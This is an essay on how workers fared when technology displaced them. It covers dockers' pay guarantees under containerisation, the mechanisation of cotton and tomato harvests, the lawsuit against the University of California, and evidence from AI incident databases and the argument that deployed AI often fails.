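The next agreement, in July 1966, had no wage guarantee and focused mostly on retirement. Employers promised $6.9 million a year for five years, or $34.5 million in total. A man of 62 or over with 25 years' service could leave with $13,000, compared with $7,920 under the first agreement. If he stayed on after qualifying, he lost $83.33 for each extra month, up to $3,000. Wages rose by 90 cents an hour, the largest increase West Coast dockers had ever negotiated. Union delegates recommended the deal by 52 votes to 30, and the members approved it.

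The timing was terrible for the younger men. These are five of the eighteen years in Keesling's series, which covers general cargo at Pacific ports:

| Year | Hours worked (millions) | Tons handled per hour | Labour cost per hour | Labour cost per ton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 23.8 | 0.84 | $4.13 | $4.94 |
| 1966 | 26.7 | 1.17 | $5.89 | $5.02 |
| 1970 | 19.7 | 2.01 | $6.94 | $3.46 |
| 1974 | 14.8 | 3.35 | $10.71 | $3.19 |
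| 1977 | 12.0 | 4.70 | $15.53 | $3.31 |

Dockworkers' hours peaked in 1966, the year the guarantee lapsed. By 1970 they had fallen by a quarter, and by 1977 by more than half, although dockworkers were then handling nearly three times as much cargo as in 1960. Output per hour had risen more than fivefold. The early productivity gains came largely from dropping the old work rules. A union that judged the future by the years from 1960 to 1966 could reasonably have thought the guarantee was a waste of money.

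The remaining work was also unevenly spread. Since 1934 the union's hiring halls had given jobs first to whoever had worked least. Boyden reports that by the early 1970s employers were hiring their skilled equipment operators as permanent "steady men", who worked long hours for high pay, while most men in the halls were down to three days a week.

On 1 July 1971 about 15,000 dockers began the first coastwide strike in 23 years. The main issues were guaranteed work, the steady men, wages and who should pack and unpack containers. The federal government won an injunction that sent the dockers back to work in October, but they walked out again in January. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology, Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969–July 1975* counts 134 days on strike by the time the dockers returned in February 1972, making the strike the longest dock strike in the country's history.

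The strike restored the guarantee, which now gave Class A men, the fully registered dockers, 36 hours' pay a week and Class B men 18. The employers accepted a liability of up to $5.2 million a year. They also agreed to pay $1 towards the guarantee for each long ton of container cargo that workers from outside the union packed or unpacked within 50 miles of a port.

Federal authorities soon undid parts of the settlement. The Pay Board, which controlled wages, cut the first year's increase from 72 cents an hour to 42, and in May a judge ruled the container charge illegal. The dockers recovered the 30 cents in 1974, after wage controls ended. The guarantee survived, and in 1973 the employers promised not to reduce the registered workforce except as men retired or left.

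As of 2024, the Pacific Maritime Association still guaranteed qualifying Class A dockers the equivalent of a 40-hour week. The association's *Pay and Benefits Fact Sheet* (2025) puts average earnings for full-time registered workers at $243,000 in 2024. That figure comes from employers and includes only people with at least 2,000 paid hours, but it shows how well the union has done for the workers who remain.

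### $62 million against $4.1 billion

The 1960 and 1966 funds totalled $62 million. Keesling estimates that employers saved about $4.1 billion in labour costs between 1960 and 1977. To calculate this, Keesling took the hours that each year's cargo would have needed at the 1960 rate, subtracted the hours dockers actually worked, and multiplied the difference by that year's hourly labour cost.

In 1977, for example, dockers handled about 56.5 million tons. At the 1960 rate of 0.837 tons an hour, that cargo would have taken 67.5 million hours, but they needed only 12 million. The 55.5 million hours saved that year, at $15.53 each, were worth about $860 million.

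On these figures the funds equalled only 1.5% of the savings, but the periods differ. The second fund ended in mid-1971, and most of the savings came later. Keesling's method gives savings of about $0.8 billion up to mid-1971, and the two funds equalled roughly 8% of that. The first fund equalled about a fifth of the savings made while it ran, and the second about a twentieth. The union had settled for a fixed sum in 1966, just before the savings rose sharply.

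The registered men also gained in ways unrelated to the two funds. Labour cost per hour nearly quadrupled between 1960 and 1977, while American consumer prices roughly doubled. Employers were paying for half as many hours by 1977, so the total wage bill was about the same as in 1960 after adjusting for inflation. Pensions also improved. For a man who kept his place on the register, these increases probably mattered more than the funds did.

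Employers also did not keep the whole $4.1 billion as profit. They had to pay for cranes, terminals and ships, and competition would have forced them to pass on to customers some of the savings from a one-third fall in labour cost per ton. The estimate also assumes that all the cargo of 1977 would have come through these ports at 1960 productivity, but some of it would surely have gone another way or not moved at all. Still, the sums were large enough that employers could almost certainly have afforded a more generous settlement. Boyden is more critical, arguing that the extra profits from the 1960s agreements helped to pay for the containers that then took the dockers' work.

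### New York guarantees an income

New York's dockers belonged to a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), and resisted containers earlier. In 1958 they refused to handle containers that non-members had packed away from the pier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology, North Atlantic Longshoremen, 1934-71* (1972) records that employers ended the dispute by assuring an arbitrator that containers would eliminate no jobs during the existing contract. A year later the employers accepted in principle that regular dockers deserved some compensation for lost work, but wanted unrestricted use of containers in exchange.

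The dockworkers' union eventually accepted smaller work gangs in exchange for a guaranteed income. In 1964 employers offered a guaranteed annual wage if the union would let them cut gangs from 20 men to 17. The union at first refused to discuss smaller gangs, and *60,000 Dockers Strike In U.S* (The Press, 1964) describes the talks breaking down over this demand. From 1966 regular dockers in New York were guaranteed 1,600 hours' pay a year, and the next contract raised this to 2,080, or 40 hours for every week of the year.

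New York's guarantee was more than dockers had elsewhere. The West Coast guarantee of 1972 was 1,872 hours a year for a Class A man and 936 for a Class B man. *Interpretation No. 248*, Crenshaw's legal memo for North Carolina's employment commission, describes a guarantee in the South Atlantic ports of 1,000 hours from February 1973, for men who had worked at least 700 hours the year before. The $13,000 payment on the West Coast rewarded older men for leaving, while New York's guarantee supported men of any age who stayed attached to the port when it had little work.

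Neither arrangement helped the rest of the city. In the mid-1950s Manhattan and Brooklyn had 283 working piers, most of them narrow, with crowded streets behind them and nowhere to stack thousands of containers. The shipping lines moved across the harbour to New Jersey, where there was room. *The Local Impact of Containerization* (Brooks, Gendron-Carrier and Rua, 2018) notes that Manhattan's port, the largest in the world in 1956, no longer handles any freight.

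Factories had clustered near the piers because moving goods was expensive, and the container removed that reason for staying. Levinson's *Container Shipping and the Decline of New York* describes the loss of the shipping lines as a major contributor to the collapse of the city's industrial base between 1967 and 1975. New York's factories had other troubles in those years, so it is hard to say how many jobs were lost because of the container. Whatever the cause, machinists who lost their jobs in Brooklyn workshops had no guaranteed income.

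### British dockers over forty years

The best evidence on what happened to individual dockers comes from Britain. The first container ships arrived there in 1966, and within about ten years containers carried 80% of the British trade suited to them. The docks in London and Liverpool were unsuitable for container shipping. Most of London's docks closed, and Felixstowe, a small port on the North Sea, became the country's largest container port.

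British dockers had unusually strong protection. A 1947 statutory scheme controlled who could work on the docks and guaranteed a minimum weekly wage. In 1967 it gave registered dockers permanent employment, and a 1972 agreement ruled out compulsory redundancy. If an employer went bankrupt, another employer had to offer work to the bankrupt firm's dockers. Margaret Thatcher's government abolished the scheme in July 1989, and more than 7,200 dockers lost their jobs over the next three years.

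In *Off the Waterfront* (2017), El-Sahli and Upward studied the effects in two ways. They first used census data from 1961 to 2011 to compare districts of England and Wales that had a major port in the 1960s with districts that did not. Their method, difference-in-differences, measures how much the gap between the two groups changed after 1961. For example, if employment fell by six percentage points in port districts and by two elsewhere, the estimated effect would be a fall of four points.

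El-Sahli and Upward then followed individuals through a 1% sample of census records. The sample included 397 men who were dockers in 1971, and they could match 361 of them with men in other manual jobs by age, education, skill level, region and local unemployment. They looked up both groups again in 1981, 1991, 2001 and 2011.

The table gives the gaps in percentage points. An asterisk marks a gap too small to distinguish from chance.

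| Year | Employment in port districts, relative to other districts | Employment of 1971 dockers, relative to similar men | Dockers who had changed occupation in the past ten years, relative to similar men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | −2.3 | +6.8 | −24.3 |
| 1991 | −4.3 | −1.1* | +11.2 |
| 2001 | −5.2 | +5.7* | −9.0* |
| 2011 | −4.1 | −1.2* | no data |

Port districts fell behind after 1971 and had not caught up forty years later. The dockers did better than similar men while the scheme protected them. When it ended, many had to change occupation, but they were about as likely as similar men to have a job in every later census, and they did not die sooner. El-Sahli and Upward conclude that the scheme's guarantees reduced the harm that containers did to dockers, rather than only postponing it.

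The number of dockers fell by almost half between 1971 and 1981, mainly because hardly anyone new joined, not because existing dockers lost their jobs. Of the 36 manual occupations that El-Sahli and Upward could compare, dock work had the lowest rate of new entrants. A school-leaver in Liverpool in 1975 who might once have followed his father onto the docks had to find other work or go without. The study of individual workers leaves him out because it covers only people who already had a job in 1971, but the figures for his district include him.

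This may explain much, but not necessarily all, of the contrast between the two sets of results. Port districts may have had more of the industries that were declining anyway, and the district comparison can't fully separate that decline from the effect of the container. People who worked in port districts in 1971, but outside the port industry, later did about as well as similar people elsewhere.

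Port workers who were not dockers faced the same decline without the guarantee. They had no advantage over similar workers in 1981, and by 2011 their employment was 7.4 points lower because more of them had retired. This supports the view that the guarantee helped dockers, although dockers and other port workers also differed in other ways.

Dockers may have suffered more than these results suggest. The records begin in 1971, when about a third of the dockers had already gone. They also contain no wages. Dockers earned about 30% more than the average man in the mid-1960s, so one who became a warehouse porter could have taken a large pay cut that the study would miss. The estimates are also rough because the study covers only 361 dockers. The figure for 2011 is compatible with an employment rate anywhere from about eight percentage points below that of similar men to six points above it. El-Sahli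 and Upward say only that dockers fared "no worse" than the comparison group, who were mostly unskilled workers and did very badly in the 1980s.

The protection also hurt the ports that had to keep their registered dockworkers. They lost business to Felixstowe, which grew partly because it was outside the scheme.

### Where the gains went

Most of the benefit went to people who had never worked on a dock. Cheap shipping let shops stock goods from the other side of the world and manufacturers make parts in one country and assemble them in another. Ducruet and colleagues estimate with an economic model that containers raised world welfare, a measure of how well off people are overall, by 3.23%. That is a large gain from one change in how people pack and move goods, but it was spread thinly across billions of people, while the losses were concentrated in particular neighborhoods.

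Some places near the new ports grew quickly. Brooks and colleagues compared American counties between 1950 and 2010. Ports may have built container terminals where they already expected growth, so the researchers used the depth of each harbour before containers arrived to separate the terminals' effect from that expected growth. Because container ships need deep water, terminals were cheaper to build in very deep harbours, and a harbour's depth had little to do with the local economy's prospects.

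By this method, a container port raised the population of counties within 100 kilometres by about 70% over the sixty years. Employment rose by less, and wages hardly changed. The effect faded with distance and disappeared beyond roughly 300 kilometres.

The growth was greatest in counties that had started with few people and little manufacturing, where land was cheap. These counties were seldom the places that had lost the work. San Francisco's shipping went across the bay to Oakland. Of the ten largest American ports in 1955, only Norfolk and Los Angeles are still in the top ten.

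Ducruet and colleagues, again using natural depth, found a less favourable pattern in port cities around the world between 1950 and 1990. Cities with deep water attracted much more shipping, but on average their populations did not grow faster as a result. Better access to markets made these cities more attractive, but the terminals took up scarce land and brought noise, lorries and dirty air, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The land used by ports also reduced the worldwide gain from container shipping by 18%.

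Both studies may be right. Brooks and colleagues studied one country over a longer period and measured growth across a wide area around each port, so a family that moved to a cheap suburb fifty kilometres from the port would count as a gain. Ducruet and colleagues looked at the port cities themselves.

The British dockers were not noticeably more likely than similar men to have changed address in any of the four decades after 1971, although the economic theory behind both studies assumes that people move to places where their wages buy more. A region can therefore gain from a new port without the gain reaching the people who worked at the old one. Retraining and income support might close some of that gap, and the evidence on them comes from many other industries as well.

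### The dispute over automation

American dockworkers are now bargaining over automated machines that move containers. In October 2024 the ILA's 45,000 members on the East and Gulf coasts struck for three days over pay and automation. The historian Stephen Mihm writes in the Taipei Times that New York City alone had more than 50,000 dockworkers in the 1950s. He expects the union to eventually lose, as he thinks it did with the container, leaving a smaller group of well-paid workers.

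The six-year contract that ILA members ratified in February 2025 at least delays that outcome. It keeps a ban on fully automated terminals and equipment, which operate without human involvement. Employers can introduce semi-automated machinery, but only with protections for union jobs. The contract expires in September 2030.

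## What happened to farm workers when the harvest was mechanised?

While dockers were bargaining over the container, machines were taking over the American cotton and tomato harvests. Most pickers had no union to win them a fund or a guaranteed wage, and the governments that helped pay for mechanisation gave them almost no support. It is hard to say how many pickers the machines displaced, because many were leaving the fields for better jobs anyway.

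### Why cotton was harder to pick than wheat

A machine can harvest wheat by cutting down the whole plant. But a cotton plant carries dozens of pods, called bolls, which open at different times over two or three months, so workers usually picked each field two or three times. They also had to keep leaves and dirt out of the fibre, because stained or dirty cotton sold for less.

Matthews writes in *Rust and Boll* that hundreds of inventors tried to build a cotton-picking machine from 1850 to 1930. They tried suction tubes, electrically charged belts and rows of teeth that stripped the plant. Stripping worked on the short, thin cotton plants of Texas, but not in the Mississippi Delta.

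The design that succeeded used spindles, thin rotating rods that reach into the plant and pull the fibre out of the boll. The fibre slid off dry spindles. John Rust, who had picked cotton as a boy, remembered that morning dew made it stick to his fingers, so he and his brother Mack wetted the spindles. In demonstrations, their machine picked one bale in a day in 1931 and five bales in a day two years later. An average worker needed 15 days to pick the 1,500 pounds of raw cotton in a bale, so the later machine did the work of about 75 people. The brothers also hoped to protect the pickers their machine would displace. But it was not durable enough for commercial use, and their company went bankrupt.

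In 1942 the manufacturer International Harvester unveiled a picker with barbed spindles, which gripped the cotton better. John Rust had rejected barbs because he thought the cotton would never come off them, but the company's engineers solved that problem. Wartime steel shortages delayed production, and the company began selling the machine in 1948.

That year workers still picked all of Louisiana's cotton by hand. By 1972 they picked less than 0.05% of it. Heinicke and Grove (2008), in *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over*, found that machines took about sixteen years to go from 10% to 90% of the national harvest. They spread from west to east, partly because of costs, which Grove and Heinicke (2003), in *Better Opportunities or Worse?*, estimated for each region. The costs below are in cents per pound of cleaned cotton, at 1960 prices:

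| Region | Year machines passed 10% of the harvest | Machine and hand cost, 1949 | Machine and hand cost, 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | 1951 | 6.9 and 13.1 | 3.3 and 10.5 |
| Mississippi Delta states | 1953 | 9.4 and 11.8 | 5.6 and 7.7 |
| Southeast | 1960 | 11.1 and 10.7 | 8.0 and 8.5 |

Machine picking was already cheaper than hand picking in the Delta in 1949, but planters there took well over a decade to switch. One reason is that until the late 1950s people still thinned and weeded cotton better than machines or chemicals could, and a planter who needed families for weeding in early summer had good reason to keep them for the harvest. Some planters also preferred to wait for workers to leave rather than dismiss them. Southeastern growers, who started later, could copy a system that mechanised every stage, and they went from 10% to 90% machine harvesting in nine years.

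Rising wages also gave planters a reason to mechanise. International Harvester's analysts calculated that a machine was worth buying once hand picking cost more than about $2.50 per 100 pounds of cotton. The average rate in Mississippi was 57 cents in 1940. Then the war took men into the army and opened up factory jobs, and by 1948 the rate had reached $2.80.

### Were workers pushed or pulled?

Economists call it "push" when machines reduce the demand for workers, and "pull" when better wages elsewhere reduce the supply. In *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect*, Peterson and Kislev (1981) thought that if push was stronger, researchers and manufacturers shared responsibility for the social costs. If pull was stronger, they thought the machines merely replaced workers who had left for better jobs, and a government that discouraged mechanisation to save jobs would be making a mistake.

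Witnesses disagreed about whether the machines displaced workers. Mae Bertha Carter, who left a farm after the mechanical pickers came, recalled, "That was the time we was told to leave the farm." Planters in the Delta told visiting researchers in 1954 that machines had displaced nobody on their land. Both accounts could be true of different farms, so economists have tried to measure the overall effect.

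| Estimate | Share due to better wages elsewhere | Share due to cheaper machine picking | Share of what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peterson and Kislev, 1986 | 79% | 21% | The two effects combined |
| Holley, 2000 | 60% | 40% | The two effects combined |
| Grove and Heinicke, main model | 4% | 47% | The whole decline in hand picking |
| Grove and Heinicke, alternative model | 26% | 10% | The whole decline |
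| Grove and Heinicke, two direct estimates | Below zero | 56% and 65% | The whole decline |

The first two rows cover a narrower question than the others. Peterson and Kislev (1986), in *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect*, and later the historian Donald Holley compared only push (machines) with pull (higher wages elsewhere), leaving out other causes such as government programmes. Grove and Heinicke asked how much of the total decline each cause explained. Their alternative model, which copies Peterson and Kislev's set-up, attributes 26% of the decline to wages and 10% to machines. Of that combined 36%, wages make up 72% and machines 28%, close to Peterson and Kislev's result. So even in a model favourable to pull, higher wages elsewhere explain only about a quarter of the decline.

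The main model includes the effect of yields, the amount of cotton grown per acre, on farmers' demand for labour, while the alternative model leaves it out. Yields rose by 81% between 1949 and 1964, as machine costs were falling. Heavier crops need more picking, so they offset part of the fall in demand for labour caused by the machines. Leaving yields out therefore makes the machines' effect look small, and Grove and Heinicke reasonably prefer the main model.

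In the main model, machine costs fell by 4.14% a year, and each 1% fall cut farmers' demand for pickers by about 1.59%. Cheaper machines therefore lowered demand by about 6.6% a year. After allowing for the effect on wages, Grove and Heinicke estimate that this reduced hand picking by 5.72% a year, or 47% of the actual annual decline of 12.3%.

That last adjustment is the weakest part of the calculation because it depends on how strongly farmers and workers responded to picking wages, and the data barely determine either response. The main model assumes that farmers barely responded to wages, so when workers left for factories, farmers in the model paid more and kept almost as many pickers. This is why the pull of factory jobs looks so small. The same assumptions imply that cheaper machines alone would have cut picking wages by 30% a year, but wages actually fell by about 2.5% a year.

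The direct estimates avoid this problem by relating hand picking directly to its possible causes, and they also attribute the largest share of the decline to machines. But they imply, implausibly, that better wages elsewhere slightly increased hand picking. Grove and Heinicke suspect that the method cannot separate the effect of outside wages from that of yields, because both were high in the West. When they instead used other studies' estimates of how farm labour responds to wages, machines accounted for 32% of the decline and outside wages for 10%.

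The studies also used different data. Peterson and Kislev's published study starts in 1930, eighteen years before farmers could buy a mass-produced picker, so they had to estimate machine prices for those years from the cost of harvesting wheat. Their period also includes the Second World War, when factory jobs probably drew workers away most strongly. Holley used the same period as Grove and Heinicke and got a result between theirs and Peterson and Kislev's.

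Separate estimates for the South and the West also attribute more of the decline to cheaper machines than to wages outside farming. In *Labor Markets, Regional Diversity, and Cotton Harvest Mechanization*, Heinicke and Grove (2005) attributed 41% of the decline in the South to machines and about 11% to wages. In the West, the figures were 31% and 8%. Machines were therefore probably the largest single cause after 1949, although the estimate of "about half" is less certain than it looks.

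### What falling wages show

Wages are a simpler way to check whether pickers left for better jobs or farmers needed fewer of them. Farmers have to pay more to keep the remaining workers when others leave for better jobs, but wages fall when farmers need fewer workers. Between 1949 and 1964, the rate for picking a given weight of cotton fell by 31% after inflation, about twice as much as the price of cotton. This suggests that demand for pickers fell faster than supply.

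Peterson and Kislev answered that hourly earnings might have risen even as the rate per pound fell, because yields were rising and a worker can pick more in an hour when each plant has more cotton. The average rate per 100 pounds fell from $4.05 in 1949–53 to $3.30 in 1959–63, at 1969 prices, but hourly farm wages in the cotton states rose from 89 to 98 cents.

They had no direct record of pickers' hourly earnings, however, and assumed that these matched the pay of other hired farm workers. For that to be true, the average picker would have had to speed up from about 22 pounds an hour to 30, a gain of 35%. The little evidence on picking speed doesn't show so large a gain. Heinicke and Grove cite Arizona data that show a slight increase, and growers in the Delta complained that pickers were getting slower because the strongest young men had left.

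The fall in wages is therefore good evidence that lower demand for pickers pushed workers off the farms, but it doesn't show that machines caused the whole drop in demand. Cheaper cotton and smaller plantings also reduce the need for pickers. The fall in wages also doesn't rule out that cities drew workers away, because wages would have fallen further if nobody had left.

### Had the pickers already gone?

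Matthews argues that the disaster people feared from the cotton picker never happened, because most sharecroppers had left the fields by the time the machine arrived. In this account, New Deal farm payments had loosened their ties to the land, and wartime factories had drawn them north.

The war helps to explain why planters bought the machine, and Grove and Heinicke accept that the pull of work elsewhere may have been stronger before 1949. But the timing doesn't fit the claim that the workers had already left when the machines arrived. In 1949 machines picked only 6% of American cotton. Over the next fifteen years, hand picking in the twelve states that Grove and Heinicke studied fell by 9.3% a year, or about three-quarters in total. The wages of the remaining pickers fell by almost a third, which should not have happened if pickers had already been scarce.

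These studies can't show whether the result was a calamity, because their data cover cotton rather than people. El-Sahli and Upward could follow individual British dockers through the census, but Grove and Heinicke cannot tell whether a picker who lost work moved to Chicago, found a job in the nearest town or stayed and got poorer. They think many who stayed did badly, since the people who left tended to have better prospects and the old cotton belt still contains some of the poorest rural areas in the country. In earlier work, Heinicke attributed at most a quarter of Black migration in the 1950s to the picking machine alone.

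Mechanisation also brought gains. Picking was exhausting, badly paid work, and in the South it was tied to segregation, which kept labour cheap. Grove and Heinicke suggest that mechanisation helped Black Americans in the long run, because landowners who no longer needed cheap pickers had less reason to block civil rights laws. But a family that lost its income in 1955 could not live on a benefit that arrived ten years later. Matthews is right that mass ruin was not inevitable, but the evidence does not support the stronger claim of "no mass immiseration".

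### The government's part

Government programmes reduced the need for pickers well before the machine went on sale. In 1933 the Agricultural Adjustment Administration, a New Deal agency, paid cotton farmers about $179 million to plough up 10.5 million acres. Planters with less land in cotton needed fewer tenants, and many dismissed them. Under the law, planters were to "endeavor in good faith" to protect their tenants, but a government lawyer warned that nobody could enforce this. Between 1930 and 1940 the share of Delta cropland farmed by tenants fell from 82% to 58%.

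After the war the government limited how much cotton each farmer could plant, and for four years the Soil Bank programme also paid farmers to plant grass instead. In 1958 farmers took 4.9 million acres out of cotton, or 29% of the land planted two years earlier. Growers in Alabama planted only about half of their cotton allowance, while those in Arizona, where the crop was more profitable, planted nearly all of theirs. Grove and Heinicke estimate that hand picking fell at about one and a half times its usual rate in the Soil Bank years, after allowing for cheaper machines. The programme was meant to reduce surpluses and support farmers' incomes, and the loss of picking jobs was a side effect.

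Public money also supported mechanisation directly. A 1946 law doubled federal funds for agricultural research, and scientists used the money to adapt all stages of cotton production to the machine, developing weedkillers, fertilisers and equipment for cleaning the dirtier cotton that machines picked. Workers got no comparable support. Proposals to retrain them or help them move failed, although Congress later set up a programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade. Governments therefore shared responsibility for the displacement whichever side is right about push and pull, since they paid growers to use fewer workers and did not help the workers who were displaced.

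### Tomatoes and the compensation test

The University of California used public money to develop a tomato harvester and a tougher tomato that could survive it. The machine cuts the whole plant in one pass, so the fruit has to ripen at about the same time. Growers had relied on Mexican contract workers, but the federal programme that admitted those workers ended in 1964, and growers quickly switched to machines. By 1969 machines harvested nearly all of California's tomatoes for canning, up from about 4% in 1961.

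Schmitz and Seckler (1970), in *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare*, compared the gains from mechanisation with the wages the pickers lost. They estimated a gross return to society of about ten dollars for every dollar that public and private developers had spent. They found that the return would still have been "highly favorable" if the displaced workers had been compensated for their lost wages. But the pickers were unorganised, so they did not demand compensation and nobody paid any.

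This is an example of the *compensation test*, which economists also call the Kaldor-Hicks criterion. A change passes if the people who gain from it could fully repay those who lose and still be better off, whether or not they actually repay them. Schmitz and Seckler estimated that the tomato harvester passed, and the margin would have been the same whether the pickers received all of their lost wages or none.

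The result depends heavily on what happens to people after they lose their jobs. The invented insurer saved £7 million a year by replacing its call centre with an AI agent. The 300 staff had earned £9 million a year between them. If none of them ever worked again, the saving alone would not cover their lost pay. If they found jobs at two-thirds of their old pay, they would lose £3 million a year between them, and the insurer could repay it all and keep £4 million. More generally, a machine that does the same work can't save more than the wages it replaces. Unless it also increases output or improves the product, it can pass the test only if some of the displaced workers find something else useful to do.

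The tomato harvester increased output, and canneries and other businesses hired more people as production grew. Choices' *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce* therefore treats the harvester's net effect on farm employment as unknown. Even if the new jobs outnumbered the lost ones, they didn't make up for the losses of pickers who weren't hired for them.

Defenders of the test argue that accepting every change with a large net gain makes most people richer over time, and that finding and paying every loser would be slow and expensive. This argument is strongest when different people lose each time and weak when the same poor group keeps losing. The test also treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone, although a picker usually needs it more than the owner of a large farm. Counting only lost wages also leaves out other harms, such as having to move away or the closure of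 small farms that couldn't afford the machine.

The test is still useful because it separates the question of whether to use a machine from the question of who should pay for the damage. Schmitz and Seckler wanted policies that would share the harvester's costs and benefits more fairly, not a ban, and the gain was large enough to leave plenty to share. The West Coast dockers received part of the gain from containers because they could stop ships from sailing, but the tomato pickers had no comparable power.

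### The lawsuit against the University of California

Farm workers' representatives tried to make the university take some responsibility. The Nation's *The Farm Workers' Next Battle* reports that the United Farm Workers told the university's governing board that the union did not oppose mechanisation, and congratulated the university on doing "a very good half of the job". Science for the People's *No Hands Touch the Land* reports that the union also asked the state to suspend research that displaced workers until someone had studied its social effects and the state had arranged compensation. James Kendrick, the university's vice-president for agricultural sciences, admitted that none of its 1,500 agricultural scientists was analysing the effects of its research. He said the university's main concern was producing food and fibre.

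In 1979 a number of farm workers and the California Agrarian Action Project, a group that supported small farmers and poor rural people, sued the university. They argued that its research on mechanisation favoured large agricultural businesses and harmed small farmers, labourers and consumers. Their longest-lasting claim relied on the Hatch Act, an 1887 law that gives federal money to agricultural research stations.

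The plaintiffs won at trial in November 1987. The judge ordered the university to set up a process for ensuring that its Hatch Act research considered everyone the law was meant to benefit, with "primary consideration for the small family farmer". In the Los Angeles Times article *UC Ordered to Alter Focus of Farm Research*, the university's lawyer said that outside interference could turn research into politics. In its editorial *Setback for Research*, the newspaper sympathised with the plaintiffs and thought the harvester had helped to concentrate tomato growing on a few big farms, but feared that the ruling would do more harm than good.

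An appeals court reversed the ruling in May 1989. Low (1989) wrote for the court in *California Agrarian Action Project, Inc. v. Regents of the University of California* that the Hatch Act never mentioned small family farmers and did not require the process the trial judge had ordered. The Department of Agriculture had reviewed and approved the research, and the court said judges should not settle national farm policy. Neither court made a finding on whether the research had hurt anyone.

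A victory would have done little for the pickers. The order put small farmers first and applied only to Hatch Act money, which was part of the federal funding that made up 3% of the research station's budget. It would have required the university to consider the effects of some future research, but it would not have compensated anyone for the effects of the tomato harvester. The case did establish that the university had no process for assessing how its research would affect any particular group, because the university said so.

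### Harm that nobody plotted

Some critics suspected that researchers had deliberately served big growers, but, as the Los Angeles Times editorial noted, nobody ever proved a conflict of interest. The political theorist Langdon Winner thought it was a mistake to look for a plot. His *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* presents the harvester as an example of a technology that favoured some people over others without anyone having planned it. Even scholars who criticised the harvester's effects said its inventors had not wanted to drive small growers out of business.

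Winner's explanation is that science, invention and profit had long reinforced one another. Large growers had the land and money to use new machines, so researchers who wanted their work to be useful designed machines for them. Those growers then became larger and could use the next machine. Even if every researcher was honestly trying to solve a technical problem, the benefits would keep going to the same people.

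One reply is that the machine was neutral and the real cause was the economic system around it. Winner agrees that this usefully corrects the idea that technology develops by itself and then reshapes society. But he thinks it can lead people to ignore the technology altogether, when its design matters too. A machine that only a large farm can afford has different effects from one that small farmers can share.

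The harm to the pickers was still a means to the growers' end, since growers bought the machine to save on wages. For their work to succeed, the researchers didn't need anyone to lose a job, but they could easily have foreseen that a machine built to save labour would put labourers out of work. If Winner is right, Kendrick's admission matters more than any hidden motive would have, because it meant that a public university had spent years developing such machines without asking anyone to find out what happened to the workers they replaced.

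## What harm is AI that works already doing?

Nobody at the University of California had studied how its tomato harvester affected the pickers. Researchers are watching AI more closely, but many of their records are of incidents, which systems that work as intended rarely cause. The clearest sign of harm from such systems is in employment data, which show that young people are finding it harder to get hired in the jobs most exposed to AI. How much of that is due to AI is still disputed.

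### What the incident databases record

Hoffmann checked the six mechanisms of harm against a random sample of 200 incidents and found that 89 involved AI failures, far more than any other mechanism. In one such failure, Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and gave wrong results for more than 19% of people in the programme. Neither the state nor the software's vendor noticed the errors until a lawsuit forced them to check.

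Generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, has a different record of harm. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) analysed 499 incidents from two public databases. For each incident, it recorded up to two harms, the people affected and every contributing failure. The table lists the five most common failures, and its last column applies the repair test.

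| What went wrong | Incidents | What would have prevented the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, often of deepfakes | 198 | Removing the user |
| Problems with how the developer collected or used data | 86 | Usually neither repair nor removal |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use | 80 | Usually neither repair nor removal |
| False information presented as fact | 56 | Repair |
| Output that did not fit the context, such as gibberish | 36 | Repair |

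The second and third rows come closest to harm from AI that works as intended. A developer that trains an image generator on artists' work without asking them does so deliberately, and the artists lose out however well the generator performs. Unwelcome use includes cases where AI images replaced the work of human artists. Because one incident can appear in several rows, these two rows together account for at most a third of the total, which is still a substantial share for databases that people associate with breakdowns and abuse.

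Most of the incidents hurt people who were not using the system, whereas an earlier analysis of 639 incidents, covering AI of all kinds, found the opposite. The difference matters because a user who gets bad answers can complain or switch to another product, while someone shown in a deepfake never chose to use one. Li and colleagues conclude that the people who benefit from generative AI often bear little of the risk.

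Job loss, addiction and over-reliance each appear only once among the 499 incidents. These counts are very weak evidence of how common such harms are. Both databases define an incident as a single event, and one also requires it to be sudden. Both databases also depend heavily on news reports, which favour striking stories such as deepfakes.

Harm that is noticeable only in aggregate can still get into the databases if someone reacts to it publicly. Li and colleagues found 26 cases in which AI-generated material overwhelmed a place meant for human work. Several magazines, for instance, closed their online submissions after receiving large numbers of machine-written stories. No single story did noticeable damage, but journalists could report an editor's decision to close submissions.

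### The argument that deployed AI often fails

Some critics think that people who worry about AI that works concede too much by assuming that it does. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argued in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that deployed AI often does not work, and that scholars, journalists and policymakers pay too little attention to this. Michigan's MIDAS system wrongly flagged more than 20,000 cases as unemployment benefit fraud. One of the accused had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. New York's transit authority continued its facial recognition programme after a trial with a reported error rate of 100%.

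Raji and colleagues call this mistake the "functionality assumption" and find it in many places. Ethics guidelines cover how to make the public trust AI, as if it had already earned that trust. Auditors of hiring software check whether it selects people from different groups at similar rates, but rarely whether its predictions are any good. Even people who fear that AI will work too well assume that it works. Raji and colleagues borrow the word "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on the industry's exaggerations.

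They see a practical drawback in assuming that a system works, because critics then give up the simplest argument against it. A product that doesn't work should not be on the market, since it has little benefit to weigh against its harms. If it does work, regulators have to weigh the two, and people will disagree about the balance. Whether a product works is also often easier to measure than whether it is fair.

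The same reasoning applies to displacement. If the invented insurer's AI agent gives poor answers, cutting 300 jobs was a bad decision, because the cheaper service is not as good as the one the staff provided. People who debate only how to compensate the staff would overlook the option of reversing that decision.

The evidence behind the argument is a set of 283 cases from 2012 to 2021, which Raji and colleagues sorted into four groups:

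- tasks that no system could do, such as detecting criminality from a face;
- engineering failures;
- failures that appear only after deployment;
- false or misleading claims about what a product can do.

They picked these cases from more than 800 because a failure of the technology had caused the harm, so the cases show how many ways AI can fail but not how often it does.

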